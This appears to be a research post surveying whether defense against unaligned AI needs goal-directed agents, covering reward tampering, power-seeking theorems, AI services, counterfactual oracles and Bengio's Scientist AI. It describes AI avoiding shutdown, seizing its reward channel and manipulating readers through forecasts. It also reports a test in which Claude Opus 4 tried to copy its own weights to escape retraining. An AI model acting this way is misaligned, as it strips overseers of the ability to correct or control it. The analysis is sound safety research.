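Grace does not know how strong this pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still choose inconsistently between gambles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) adds that a system arguably has to be somewhat goal-directed already for the pressure toward goals to affect it. A critic pointed out that Grace ultimately defines preferences in terms of behavior, so Shah's construction might still apply. The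 critic has a point about definitions, but people will correct a program that wastes its user's money, however they describe its inner states.

### An argument in two parts

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in the second half of 2026, commenting on the essay in which Shah gave the example of the apples, bananas and cherries. He argued that training grades AI systems on later outcomes, so strategies that run in circles get poor grades and disappear. He said training would also eliminate a preference for some exact history. As evidence, he cited the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, arguing that systems with such arbitrary preferences would have been too incoherent to hack their way out.

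Another participant replied that the argument needs two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the system, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to a system, it will pursue convergent instrumental subgoals once it is competent enough.

On this account, Shah's point was only that the first part is necessary. Training on outcomes is a good way to supply it, and developers already train models this way. The participant strongly expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knew of no conclusive proof and thought this left an important opportunity for alignment research.

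The participant imagined a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market who don't care about ending up with the most play money and only want prices to show numbers they find funny. A competent trader could exploit them endlessly, but they would not mind. Someone answered that they would soon run out of money, after which coherent traders would set the prices. Both are right, because competition can determine who has influence in the market without changing what the teenagers want. But competition has this effect only if losing money also means losing influence, which would not be the case if the school gave every student new play money each morning.

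The first part of the argument may also be true only to a degree. *Foom and Doom 2* traces several of Yudkowsky's views to the expectation that superintelligent AI will by default be a "pure consequentialist", which cares only about results. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed this and might accept an impure version. An impure consequentialist might want the power grid to be secure but also care about staying within its permissions, much as Carlsmith hopes. Training that grades only the result does not reward staying within permissions.

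### Reward tampering

Training on outcomes can also lead a system to care about the wrong outcome. Researchers have long worried that an agent built to maximize its reward, such as the theoretical AIXI, would seize control of whatever delivers the reward. Shah notes that this is a problem with explicit reward maximization and that developers may not have to build AI that way. He also cites a remedy by Daniel Dewey, in which an agent uses its current standards to judge any proposed change to them. Shah admits that he doesn't know how to build systems that reliably avoid the problem.

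Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a more general argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Suppose a box displays a number that accurately indicates how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with two hypotheses, that its reward depends on the number on the box and that it depends on whatever the camera sees. The agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. The reward would go up, and the agent would learn that controlling the camera produces more reward than improving the world. It would then have reason to stop people from taking the paper away.

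The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, plans rationally under uncertainty, has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended, and can run the test without giving up much. It also assumes that some way of securing the reward exists and that a sufficiently advanced agent can defeat people who try to stop it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would probably interfere with its reward, with catastrophic consequences. They do not claim this holds for all intelligent systems, and they allow that people might contest or avoid nearly all of the assumptions. A system that imitates people, or that plans only a short way ahead, might not behave like this. A defender trained by reward to keep a measure of national security high for decades fits the assumptions much more closely.

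### Theorems about power

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a broader result in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). Most later theorems on the subject extend their model, as the philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

The model is a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action that takes it to another state, and it receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. A reward *t* steps away counts only *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> as much as an immediate one, where *γ* is below 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

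Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from *s* onward, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the agent's ability to do well across the goals it might have.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down forever or go through a door into a room and stay in one of its two corners. Assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two corners in all six possible ways. The formula's value for shutdown is the average reward there, which is 2. Its value for the doorway is the average reward of the better corner, which is about 2.67, because that reward is 3 in four of the arrangements and 2 in the other two. A patient agent enters the room in those four arrangements and shuts down in the other two, where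 shutdown has the reward of 3. If the room had 99 corners and there were 100 different rewards, the agent would shut down in only 1% of the arrangements.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. A state that offers a copy of every option available from another state has at least as much power as that state under most rearrangements of the rewards. Moving toward the larger set of options is also optimal at least as often as moving toward the smaller one, provided the agent cannot reach either set any other way. They conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, and they conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

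Shah and Critch co-wrote the paper, and its result is compatible with Shah's construction. Some rewards make it optimal to twitch or to shut down, but they are a minority when rewards are attached to states and shuffled among them.

An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) assumes that extra resources would let the agent achieve strictly more, instead of counting goals. One of its examples is an agent that does not care what happens in the region where humans live. If that region contains usable resources, the agent's best strategy is to take them. Much of this alarming conclusion is already contained in the assumptions.

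### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs far more than these theorems provide. He separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The argument for risk needs a third, that many agents would pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

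He first objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over. An agent that wanted to save whales would also benefit from keeping its options open. Gallow has argued that disempowering humans might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

His second objection applies the same counting to a modified example. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room still has two corners, the highest of 102 different rewards falls in Dreamland in 100 of every 102 arrangements, or about 98%. By the earlier reasoning, most agents would then choose to count sheep forever. Either this is true and the danger is easy to remove, or it is absurd because any sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike,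 in which case counting states is not a good way to predict behavior.

Thorstad points out in a third objection that an agent acts on the values it has, and that the number of ways to rearrange those values is little evidence of how likely it was to acquire different ones. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her did not come close to having the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime but does not make the person more likely to commit one.

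Because of these objections, we can't directly infer that what is true of most rewards is true of most AI systems. The objections don't show that training will produce good values, and Thorstad's evidence for that is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. But a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when it has a task. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to steal and back up its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, after testers led it to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it.

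A defense could be necessary even if Thorstad's third claim, that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, is false, because a single such agent could be enough. But if few systems seek such power, a goal-directed defender is also less likely to seek it. His critique therefore weakens both the case for an extreme defense and the case against a goal-directed one.

Theorems about agents also leave out the details of real machines. One commenter described how a chess program might learn to shut down other software despite having no information about that software. The program searches so many positions that the computer runs out of memory. The operating system closes other programs to free memory, the search improves, and training reinforces the heavy memory use. This is a thought experiment, and a limit on the program's memory would prevent the problem. But a proof that the program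 only chooses legal chess moves would not have revealed it.

### What follows for a defense

None of these results establishes whether a sufficient defender must be goal-directed. Shah's construction shows that every successful defense trivially maximizes some utility function. This is true of a government, its engineers and a planning program that together secure a power grid, but it gives no reason to think that the program has a goal.

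Money pumps are a more practical concern, because a defense faces opponents who look for inconsistencies. Suppose a security agency will move its experts from hospitals to the power grid when it hears of a threat there, from the grid to the water supply, and from the water supply back to hospitals. If each move takes a day, an attacker could keep the experts traveling indefinitely by raising the three alarms in turn. The agency needs a consistent ranking of its priorities to prevent this, but officials can write one down without any AI acquiring a goal of its own.

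The results on power and reward tampering concern the risks a goal-directed AI defender might pose, not whether defense against unaligned AI requires one. A proof that it does would have to show that every adequate combination of people and machines includes a goal-directed AI agent. Kosoy's claim that planning such a defense is goal-directed almost by definition does not establish this. A formal bound on how likely a predictor is to be dangerous, like the one Scientist AI's designers offer, would still leave open whether the predictor could protect anyone.

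Limits on computation may offer the most promising way to prove that defense requires goal-directed agents. A policy that responds arbitrarily to every history needs an entry for each one. With only two possible observations per step, there are 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, histories of 300 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system must therefore follow some much shorter description, and "do whatever best achieves this goal" is a short description of much useful behavior. For this reason, a commenter suspected that general intelligence requires goals in practice. Shah answered that a randomly twitching robot has a short description too, but he accepted the broader point as an argument about efficiency. Turning it into a theorem about defense would require showing that every other short description, including "predict what the engineers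 need to know", performs worse at the task.

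## Design proposals using AI services, oracles and imitation

No theorem rules out a capable defender without long-term goals, so some researchers have tried to design one. Their proposals include dividing large jobs among many limited systems, restricting an AI to answering questions, and having an AI copy people or do what people would approve of. A design on paper is weak evidence that such a defender would work, but it has to specify what the AI does and what people do, so critics can look for where a long-term goal might arise anyway.

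### Many services, each with one task

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a large collection of AI services instead of the single, all-capable mind that people often picture. Each service does one kind of task within fixed limits on time and resources, and then stops. Drexler's example is a superhuman translator. It might draw on extensive knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but only to translate text, and acquiring money or avoiding shutdown would not improve the translation.

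The collection could still do almost anything, because some services would build new ones. If a hospital needed software to read a new kind of scan, a development service could train it. AI could speed up AI research in the same way without any system rewriting itself. Drexler also expects developers to keep services narrow, because a service that spends effort on anything else does its own task less efficiently. Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* compares this to how engineers optimize a racecar for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, instead of trying to make one vehicle that does everything.

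Even open-ended work such as engineering divides into parts of this kind. In Drexler's sketch, one component talks to the client about what to build, another turns the answer into technical specifications, and others generate designs and test them in simulation. None is tasked with improving itself or bringing about a particular future. To help defend against unaligned AI, such services might find flaws in software, design vaccine factories, or suggest several strategies with the costs and risks of each.

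Drexler would score advice only by what would happen if people followed it, to avoid rewarding persuasiveness. Suppose a strategy is worth 10 points if officials adopt it, and there is a 30% chance that they will. It scores 10, not 3, so making it sound more attractive doesn't raise its score. Drexler warns that competition between developers may still favor services that provide the advice people want to hear.

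Shah described a small version with only two services. A planner spends an hour making a plan for some goal. An executor then spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for the step after that. A thousand runs of the executor could complete a project without any single run needing to have the whole project as its goal.

However, a system that works for only an hour can still produce a plan that covers twenty years, and the executor's instructions can carry that plan forward. Dai asked why a time limit would prevent a plan for curing cancer from causing human extinction, or from deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan, not the service, and that people should find them easier to spot and fix there, though he couldn't really say why. Peter McCluskey, another participant in the discussion of Shah's summary, thought Drexler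 would consider "cure cancer" too broad a task to give to software, and would want people to break it down first. Breaking the task down is safer, but it leaves people with more of the planning.

Training a service on short tasks may also fail to give it short-term aims. If a system learns that money helps it score well, it might also value money it could only use in later tasks. Shah expected training to discourage this, because a system that spent its time earning money for later would score badly on the current task. Researchers can test experimentally whether training has this effect.

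Shah disagrees with Drexler mainly about performance. In image recognition and language, single systems that learned a whole task from data have overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts. Shah therefore expected services to come first, but unified agents to do better at most tasks once someone could build them.

Language models have since complicated both views. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticizes Drexler for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. His report had left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. In 2023, Drexler answered this kind of criticism by pointing out that a general model can still do narrow jobs, and that its generality makes it easier to specialize. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people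 would probably build them. If agents are easier to build, services are no less capable, but there may be less time to use them before dangerous agents arrive.

### A world that prepares first

Time matters because Drexler's most important claim about defense applies to a world that already has superintelligent-level security services. He argues that such a world need not be vulnerable to superintelligent agents, even if those agents have goals that people do not share.

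Drexler's reasoning starts from the fact that power is relative. An AI that is superhuman at breaking into computers has a decisive advantage only if the computers' owners lack comparable help. It may achieve very little if equally capable services have already found and repaired the flaws. He notes that some practical operating systems already have mathematically proven security guarantees.

He describes the preparation in four steps:

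1. Some services invent attacks while others design defenses against them. Simulations can make the attackers' methods work better than they would in reality, while giving the defenders far greater resources.
2. Defenders put the successful designs in place before any dangerous agent exists.
3. Surveillance establishes an upper limit on the physical harm that each untrusted party could do.
4. Security forces block threats, with a generous margin for error.

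Drexler says a crude version would require severe restrictions on everyone, while a well-designed one could be milder. He prefers this to having a single AI with the right values take control of the world. He thinks nobody could define human values in a way most people would accept, nobody would trust an AI to optimize the world, and powerful rivals would try to stop it before it took control. If he is right, a defense does not need a goal-directed AI ruler.

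The plan depends on a period of what Drexler calls "unopposed preparation", and Dai asked where that period would come from. Dai argued that once planning services existed, someone could almost immediately make an agent by connecting one to an executor and the internet. Shah suggested that Drexler would not expect this agent to be much more capable than everyone else's services. Dai replied that the world would then need no special preparation against agents, yet Drexler describes such preparation at length.

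Shah then suggested that very long-term planning might be one of the last abilities to arrive, because existing methods produced systems that optimized over limited periods. Dai found this plausible but did not think Drexler had argued it. McCluskey pointed to another assumption in Drexler's analysis, that fairly responsible organizations will develop powerful services well before anyone else has equally powerful AI. He thought this plausible too, but called it one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

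AI services that create risk may also arrive before services that reduce it. Dai worried that the services that reduce risk, such as predicting how a new technology will disrupt society, need broad judgment and have few past examples to learn from. Designing a weapon may need only narrow technical skill. Shah agreed that the dangerous services could arrive first.

The breach of July 2026 is a small example of attack capabilities arriving before defenses, since OpenAI's models could break into another company's systems before anyone had rebuilt the world's software to withstand them. Those models were far weaker than the agents Drexler had in mind, so there may still be time to prepare. But his claim is conditional on that preparation, so it could be true and still help no one. One participant in a related debate put the chance of getting both powerful AI services and very good global coordination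 at perhaps 5%, but stressed that the number was made up.

Speed is another reason people give for wanting a goal-directed defender. A commenter on Drexler's 2023 update argued that others will build unified agents anyway, and that only aligned "guardian" agents could observe, decide and act as quickly as those agents. Someone replied that a system that rewrites itself would fail any serious acceptance test, because the system in use would no longer be the one engineers had tested. The commenter answered that the argument didn't depend on self-modification, because a single system that observes the whole situation can respond faster and more coherently than many services that must pass messages to each other.

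Drexler had partly answered this in 2019 by distinguishing split-second decisions from strategy. He expects people to delegate the split-second decisions that missile defense and financial trading require, but strategy usually allows more time. American officials have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very rapid response to an attack. Defenders could likewise approve responses to particular kinds of attack in advance, and choose from prepared options when something unexpected happens. A clever opponent would look for attacks that the approved responses don't cover. That is a good argument for giving a fast, well-coordinated system wide discretion, but only during the attack.

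### Oracles whose answers go unread

An oracle seems to leave all action to people. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates oracles as strictly safer than AI systems that can act freely, but warns that they are not particularly safe, because people may fall for manipulation or come to depend on them.

Manipulation can arise even if developers reward an oracle only for accuracy. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Since either forecast would come true, the oracle has to choose between them on some basis other than accuracy.

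Rewarding an oracle for accuracy can favor a forecast that causes a worse outcome. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, and a forecast of 10% would not change that, but a forecast of 99% would cause a panic and raise the chance to 99%. Under squared error, a common penalty for forecasts, an oracle that reports *p* when the true chance is *q* has an expected penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The 10% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The 99% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² ≈ 0.01, because it makes the outcome nearly certain. Rubi and Johannes fear that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead.

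*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) proposed what researchers now call a *counterfactual oracle*. On a small, random fraction of questions, a machine hides the answer until the outcome is known, and the oracle learns only from those cases. In the bank example, a hidden forecast of 99% would leave the chance of failure at 10%, so the expected penalty would be about 0.88. The oracle does best by reporting 10%, the chance that the bank fails if nobody reads the forecast.

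A defense could use such forecasts as warnings of what will happen if nobody responds. It could also ask for the report that a team of experts would write after studying a problem for a year. But training is slow because the oracle learns only from questions whose answers are hidden. If defenders ask 2,000 questions a year and hide 1% of the answers, it learns from 20 cases a year. Some of the hidden answers may also be warnings that people badly needed. Hiding only unimportant answers would avoid this, but the oracle might then learn to treat important questions differently.

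Information can also leak. People who do not get an answer will probably rephrase the question and ask again. If they read the second answer, the first answer no longer forecasts a world that the oracle has not influenced.

Rubi and Johannes describe a similar problem with two oracles. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask their own oracle about future semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer, but accounts for people reading the other's. By predicting each other's predictions, the two can settle on the kind of self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to prevent. The companies could avoid this by hiding both answers at the same time, but rival defenders would have to agree to do so.

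Developers might instead ask an oracle about an imaginary world in which nobody can build oracles. Its answers might include useful alignment research, but they would be a poor guide to delaying dangerous AI in the real world. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to answer such questions, because there are no real outcomes from the imaginary world to train it on.

Even a well-trained oracle may need secure containment. In the discussion of *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant wanted an oracle that would not try to escape as a way of getting better at answering questions. Another was unsure how capable an AI the design assumed, and thought someone still had to work out what level of capability would be both safe and useful. To serve as a defense, the oracle must also be capable enough to help against an unaligned AI.

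### Oracles that ignore their own effects

In a comment on Shah's essay, Byrnes proposed dealing with manipulation more directly, using an oracle that searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and gives its best guess without ever modeling the effects of its answer. It could not set out to deceive anyone, because deception requires predicting how someone will react to a message.

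He also imagined a model of the world that people could browse like an encyclopedia. They could look up Alzheimer's disease and find its causes explained in terms of other entries, or test how journalists and politicians would react to a new political movement. Defenders could use it to explore the consequences of a policy while doing the planning themselves.

Byrnes called it an open question how to build such an oracle. Part of the difficulty, Rubi and Johannes explain, is that an oracle trained on historical data learns from outcomes its answers never affected. An oracle that would exploit its influence can therefore score as well in training as one that ignores it, and the two differ only once people start acting on their answers. Developers could try to remove an oracle's knowledge of its own existence, but it might infer this again from a fact as simple as machines being able to make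 predictions. A later design, Scientist AI, is meant to solve this problem through its training method.

Even an oracle that ignores its own effects could recommend a dangerous plan, as the power grid planner might, so people would still have to check its advice.

### Kosoy's objections to oracles

Kosoy thinks people cannot do much of the planning themselves. She considers counterfactual oracles, and systems built from many of them, the best counterargument to this view. In such a system, an oracle breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of it break those down further, and others combine the answers. If each question leads to ten smaller ones, three rounds produce a thousand small questions. No copy has to consider the whole project. But Kosoy expects that these systems won't be both safe and competitive, for three reasons.

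First, forecasting is hard when a system doesn't know which features matter. An imitator, for example, has to get the spelling right as well as the facts. Caution makes this worse, since a safe oracle should refuse to answer when plausible theories about the world disagree. One of those theories might be *malign*, meaning it predicts well until a wrong answer would do serious damage. Suppose an oracle has to predict an expert's report with 200 details, and for each detail there is an independent 99% chance that all the theories agree. They agree on the whole report only 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 13% of the time. Defenders could get more answers by asking short questions about the details that matter, but they would have to know which details matter.

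Kosoy also thinks that a competitive AI may have to improve itself repeatedly, and that this alone may require long-term planning. Drexler's services are the most direct reply, because they would improve AI through limited research tasks while people set the direction. Developers have started to work this way, and by 2023 Drexler could point to language models that helped train other language models. But critics doubt that services would keep up with an agent that had its own reasons to improve, because services improve only as much as people tell them to, and people can be slow and cautious.

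Her third objection concerns the hypothetical scenarios that an oracle considers. Defenders might ask an oracle what a team of experts will have written a year from now. If there is some chance that an unaligned AI will have taken control by then, an accurate forecast may include what that AI would write in the experts' place, such as instructions that would help it seize power today. This could happen even if the AI does not yet exist.

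Training the oracle only on unread answers makes this attack less certain but does not remove the danger. The future AI would exist in a scenario where nobody read the answer. It would have to spend effort to help a version of itself in a different scenario, and whether it would do so depends on how it makes decisions. One participant in a debate about this attack concluded that people should not use any oracle that gives long answers. Another thought this went too far, since such an oracle might still be the best option if the attack were unlikely enough.

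Limiting answer length helps, because a choice among four options leaves little room for a hidden message. Asking about next week instead of next year also helps. But both limits make the oracle less useful for long-term planning, which Kosoy thinks a defense needs most. Her objections are therefore much stronger against oracles that write whole strategies than against those that answer short factual questions.

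### Imitation and approval

An AI could also do long-term work by copying someone who has long-term goals. Defenders might train a system on thousands of hours of work by people who respond to cyberattacks and then run ten thousand copies of it. A more capable imitator should only copy those people more accurately, whereas a person who became more capable would get better at achieving their own aims.

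Christiano's *approval-directed agent* works in a similar way. It estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Any concern for the distant future comes from the overseer's judgment. Unlike an imitator, the agent can choose actions that the overseer would never have thought of. Christiano considered this design because imitating a person well may be harder than doing the same task in a very different way.

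Dai thought this freedom made approval riskier than imitation. A person usually considers a few familiar options, but the agent searches for the action with the highest estimated rating, and that estimate may be badly wrong. If all the options are equally good and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve, the best-looking of 10 options will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9. Shah answered that imitation has related problems, since an imitator can predict people wrongly and will also copy their mistakes.

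Dai also questioned whether imitation avoids goals. If the person being copied is pursuing a goal, the imitator can predict what they would do in a new situation only by working out what would serve that goal, which is the same kind of reasoning a goal-directed agent uses. An imitator that could not do this would fail in new situations and be more like a tool than an agent.

Shah accepted part of this, since an imitator would pursue subgoals that it had seen the person pursue. If the person bought more computers for a project, so would the imitator. But he expected it to lack subgoals of its own, because it would be uncertain about what the person wanted. It would take an unfamiliar resource only if it was confident that the person would. Otherwise it would watch the person or ask.

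*The Off-Switch Game*, a simple mathematical model that Shah cites, shows how uncertainty can have this effect. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 70% chance that its plan is worth +10 to a person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 4, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it leaves the decision to a person who knows which case is true, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, and the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The AI therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

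The advantage disappears if the AI becomes certain that its plan is good, and it can become a disadvantage if the person often judges wrongly. In his reply, Shah also assumed an imitator that keeps learning and can detect its own uncertainty, which he admitted ordinary imitation methods do not guarantee. A system trained with those methods might take the unfamiliar resource, leave it alone, or burn it so that nobody else could have it.

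This is a serious problem for defense because an intelligent attacker can deliberately create situations that nobody has seen before. A cautious imitator would then stop to ask questions when it most needed to act, while a less cautious one would have to extrapolate.

Language models add another concern because they learn to imitate many people. Drexler warned in 2023 that such models could readily play the part of a dangerous agent, whether or not that served any goal of their own. Defenders who want a model to use the judgment of a good security engineer have to make sure it keeps imitating one.

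### How much planning each design leaves to people

| Design | What the AI works out | What people work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Technical designs, strategic options and rapid responses | Which strategy to follow and when to change it |
| Planner and executor that each work for an hour | The plan and how to carry out each step | The goal, and whether the plan is acceptable |
| Counterfactual oracle | What would happen if nobody read its answer | Which questions to ask, and what to do about the answers |
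| Oracle that ignores its own effects | Its best answer to each question | Which questions to ask, and what to do about the answers |
| Approval-directed agent | Which action an overseer would rate highest | How each action serves the long-term aim |
| Imitator | What a particular person would do next | The aims and methods that it copies |

How much of the planning people do also depends on how they use the design. With an oracle, they do most of it only if they keep their questions short. The planner does most of the work if people give it a broad goal and barely read the result. With an imitator, people's planning comes in mainly through the examples it learns from, so it may have to plan for itself when circumstances change.

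If Kosoy is right that people can't compete while doing a sizable share of the planning themselves, the narrow uses will be too weak against a capable opponent. Defenders would then have to rely on complete strategies, chains of instructions or imitated planners, and these are the uses most likely to bring back long-term aims. The designs have the best chance when the defense is made up of many separate projects, because people can then keep the long-term aim themselves and give the AI tasks with a definite end.

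## The Scientist AI design and its formal safety argument

Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for an oracle that does not exploit its influence over the people who read its answers. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, leads the project. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) sets out a research plan for an AI that explains and predicts the world but pursues no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) gives a more exact design and a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous system.

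### Understanding without acting

In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 plan, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and *affordances*, meaning the actions open to it. A fully paralyzed person, for example, may be brilliant and determined but unable to change anything. They argue that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control. They would keep the intelligence, leave out the goals and limit the system's actions to stating probabilities.

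Under the Scientist AI proposal's definition, a system has a goal if it favors one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program favors winning. A program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs, and learns only to match its probabilities to the evidence, favors neither animal. It would acquire a preference if its developers weighted cats twice as heavily as dogs in training.

They foresee three uses for such a system. As a research tool, it would compare rival theories and choose the experiment that would best distinguish them, which people would then carry out. As a guardrail, it would estimate the harm another AI's proposed action might do and block the action if the estimate was too high. It could also help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and how to build one. Using an ordinary AI agent for that research would be risky because it might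 put a back door in the new system's code.

Goals might still emerge in a system that starts without them, so the plan includes several precautions. The system would keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to pursue a goal across multiple answers. Users could also ask about a hypothetical world in which nobody acts on the answer, as with a counterfactual oracle.

Hypothetical questions create a problem when their premise contradicts what the AI has learned. The probability of *Y* given *X* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *X*. If the premise *X* is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer is formally correct, and a system could give whichever answer best steered people. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the guardrail reject questions with a nearly impossible premise.

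As another precaution, the AI gives more weight to simpler theories of its data, halving a theory's starting weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. Ten extra bits of hidden instructions would reduce that weight by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. This partly answers Kosoy's worry about malign theories. But a good theory of the world must already describe many scheming people, so adding one more schemer might take few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues agree that this threat needs more research.

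### From documents to probabilities

The 2026 design begins with the training data. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. For Scientist AI, developers would convert most documents into records that someone made a claim, with the source and date. For example, if a manufacturer claimed in a 2025 brochure that its power grid controllers reject updates from strangers, the data would record that the manufacturer made this claim. That record would be true even if the claim were false. Developers would record only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts.

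Developers would then train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability that one statement is true given others. A second component, the Explainer, proposes possible explanations for each record, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are. For the brochure, one explanation must always be that the controllers really do reject such updates, and another might be careless marketing. The Predictor is therefore trained to estimate the likelihood of facts that nobody has observed directly, as well as what people tend to say.

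The Predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, an average of the probabilities given by every theory, weighted by each theory's simplicity and fit to the data. Relying on this average can be much more cautious than relying on the best single theory. Suppose three theories estimate the chance that a repair will cause a blackout. The first has 60% of the weight and puts the chance at 0.1%, the second has 30% and puts it at 1%, and the third has 10% and puts it at 50%. The average is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.4%, over 50 times the leading theory's estimate.

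This design avoids one of Kosoy's objections to imitation. The Predictor rates whether statements are true, so it does not have to predict how an expert would word or spell them.

The design is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues list what the conversion of documents must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also assume that plain factual statements will keep their ordinary meaning for the Predictor in fields where the data contain many claims but few confirmed facts. They say that developers of a real system should test this assumption. Military and political strategy are such fields, and a defense would need good predictions about both.

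### Training that ignores consequences

The safety argument relies heavily on *consequence-invariant training*, in which developers never reward, rank or select a Predictor based on what happens when people use its answers. They train it on a fixed set of data and judge it only by how closely it approximates the posterior. They may not even choose between two finished versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release, because a version that made the world more predictable would have an advantage. Later observations can be added to the data only for a future training run.

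The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. It might correctly predict that one of its forecasts would cause a panic, but training would never have rewarded it for causing panic.

Bengio and colleagues also define the condition formally. For example, a marker might start at a random position on a ring of 12, and publishing the Predictor's forecasts might nudge it. Rotating the position labels by four places changes neither the past nor any probability that someone could have assigned in advance. Training meets the condition if it treats a Predictor the same as its twin, which is identical except that its labels are rotated. Training that rewarded a Predictor for bringing the marker to position 3 would fail, because it would not equally reward the twin for bringing the marker to position 7.

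This protection is weaker for outcomes that have no such twin, and it is hard to think of a twin for an AI takeover. Bengio and colleagues call the dependence on symmetries "a critical caveat" but do not analyze it. They also say it is difficult to tell from a Predictor's answers whether its training met the condition. Outsiders would probably have to inspect the training, which a company or government might not allow.

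Forecasts can still be self-fulfilling. For example, a bank that would otherwise probably survive could fail because someone published a 99% forecast of its failure. Scientist AI's Predictor treats publication as an event with its own effects, and estimates what would happen after each possible forecast. Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the *scaffold*, then chooses between the forecasts using human-readable rules, such as preferring the one likely to do less harm.

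This makes the choice visible, but it requires a Predictor that can model how people react to what they read. Byrnes's proposed oracle would never model those reactions. If someone rewrote the scaffold to pick whichever answer had the most useful effect on the reader, the system would be skilled at manipulating people.

### The guardrail

The scaffold also decides whether to release an answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. The design measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm.

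If nobody publishes a forecast, the bank's log-odds of failing are ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2. Publishing a 99% forecast raises them to ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6, an increase of 6.8, while publishing a 10% forecast leaves them unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the first forecast and release the second.

The 2025 plan describes how a guardrail could check another AI's actions when a safety rule is vague. The guardrail would consider every plausible reading of the rule, estimate the chance that the action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if that chance is too high. For example, a narrow reading of "never obstruct an auditor" allows the power grid agent to schedule disruptive repairs for audit days, but a broader reading forbids this, so the guardrail would probably block it. The drawback is that the guardrail would also block some harmless actions.

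### A bound on dangerous Predictors

The guardrail uses the Predictor to check the Predictor's own answers, so a bad enough Predictor could let its own harmful answers through. The 2026 bound addresses this possibility. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified catastrophe by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers.

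They expect a Predictor with unlimited computing power to match the posterior. Real training stops earlier, so they need to know how likely it is to produce a dangerous Predictor along the way. They sort all possible Predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have about the same total error. The bound then uses two quantities:

- *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
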